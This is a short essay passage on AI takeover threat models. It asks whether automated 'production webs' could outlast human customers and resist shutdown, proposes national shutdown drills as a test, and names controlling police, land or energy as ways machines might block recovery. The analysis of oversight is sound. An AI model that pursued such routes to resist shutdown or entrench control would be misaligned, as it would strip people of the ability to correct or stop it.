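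The route through economic competition depends on the same ability, since a production web could outlast its human customers only if it could supply itself with energy, materials and spare parts. It also depends on whether people could still shut the web down, which regular drills would test. If a country could disconnect its automated companies for a month and still feed everyone, people could still regain control. If each drill was harder than the last, or governments stopped holding them because they cost too much, there would be much stronger reason to expect a permanent loss of control.

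Even then, a failed shutdown would not make the loss permanent if people could rebuild what they needed and try again. Proponents would need evidence that the machines could prevent this indefinitely, for example by controlling the police or the land and energy needed to rebuild. Evidence that people had regained control of a heavily automated industry after years of depending on it would weaken the proponents' case.
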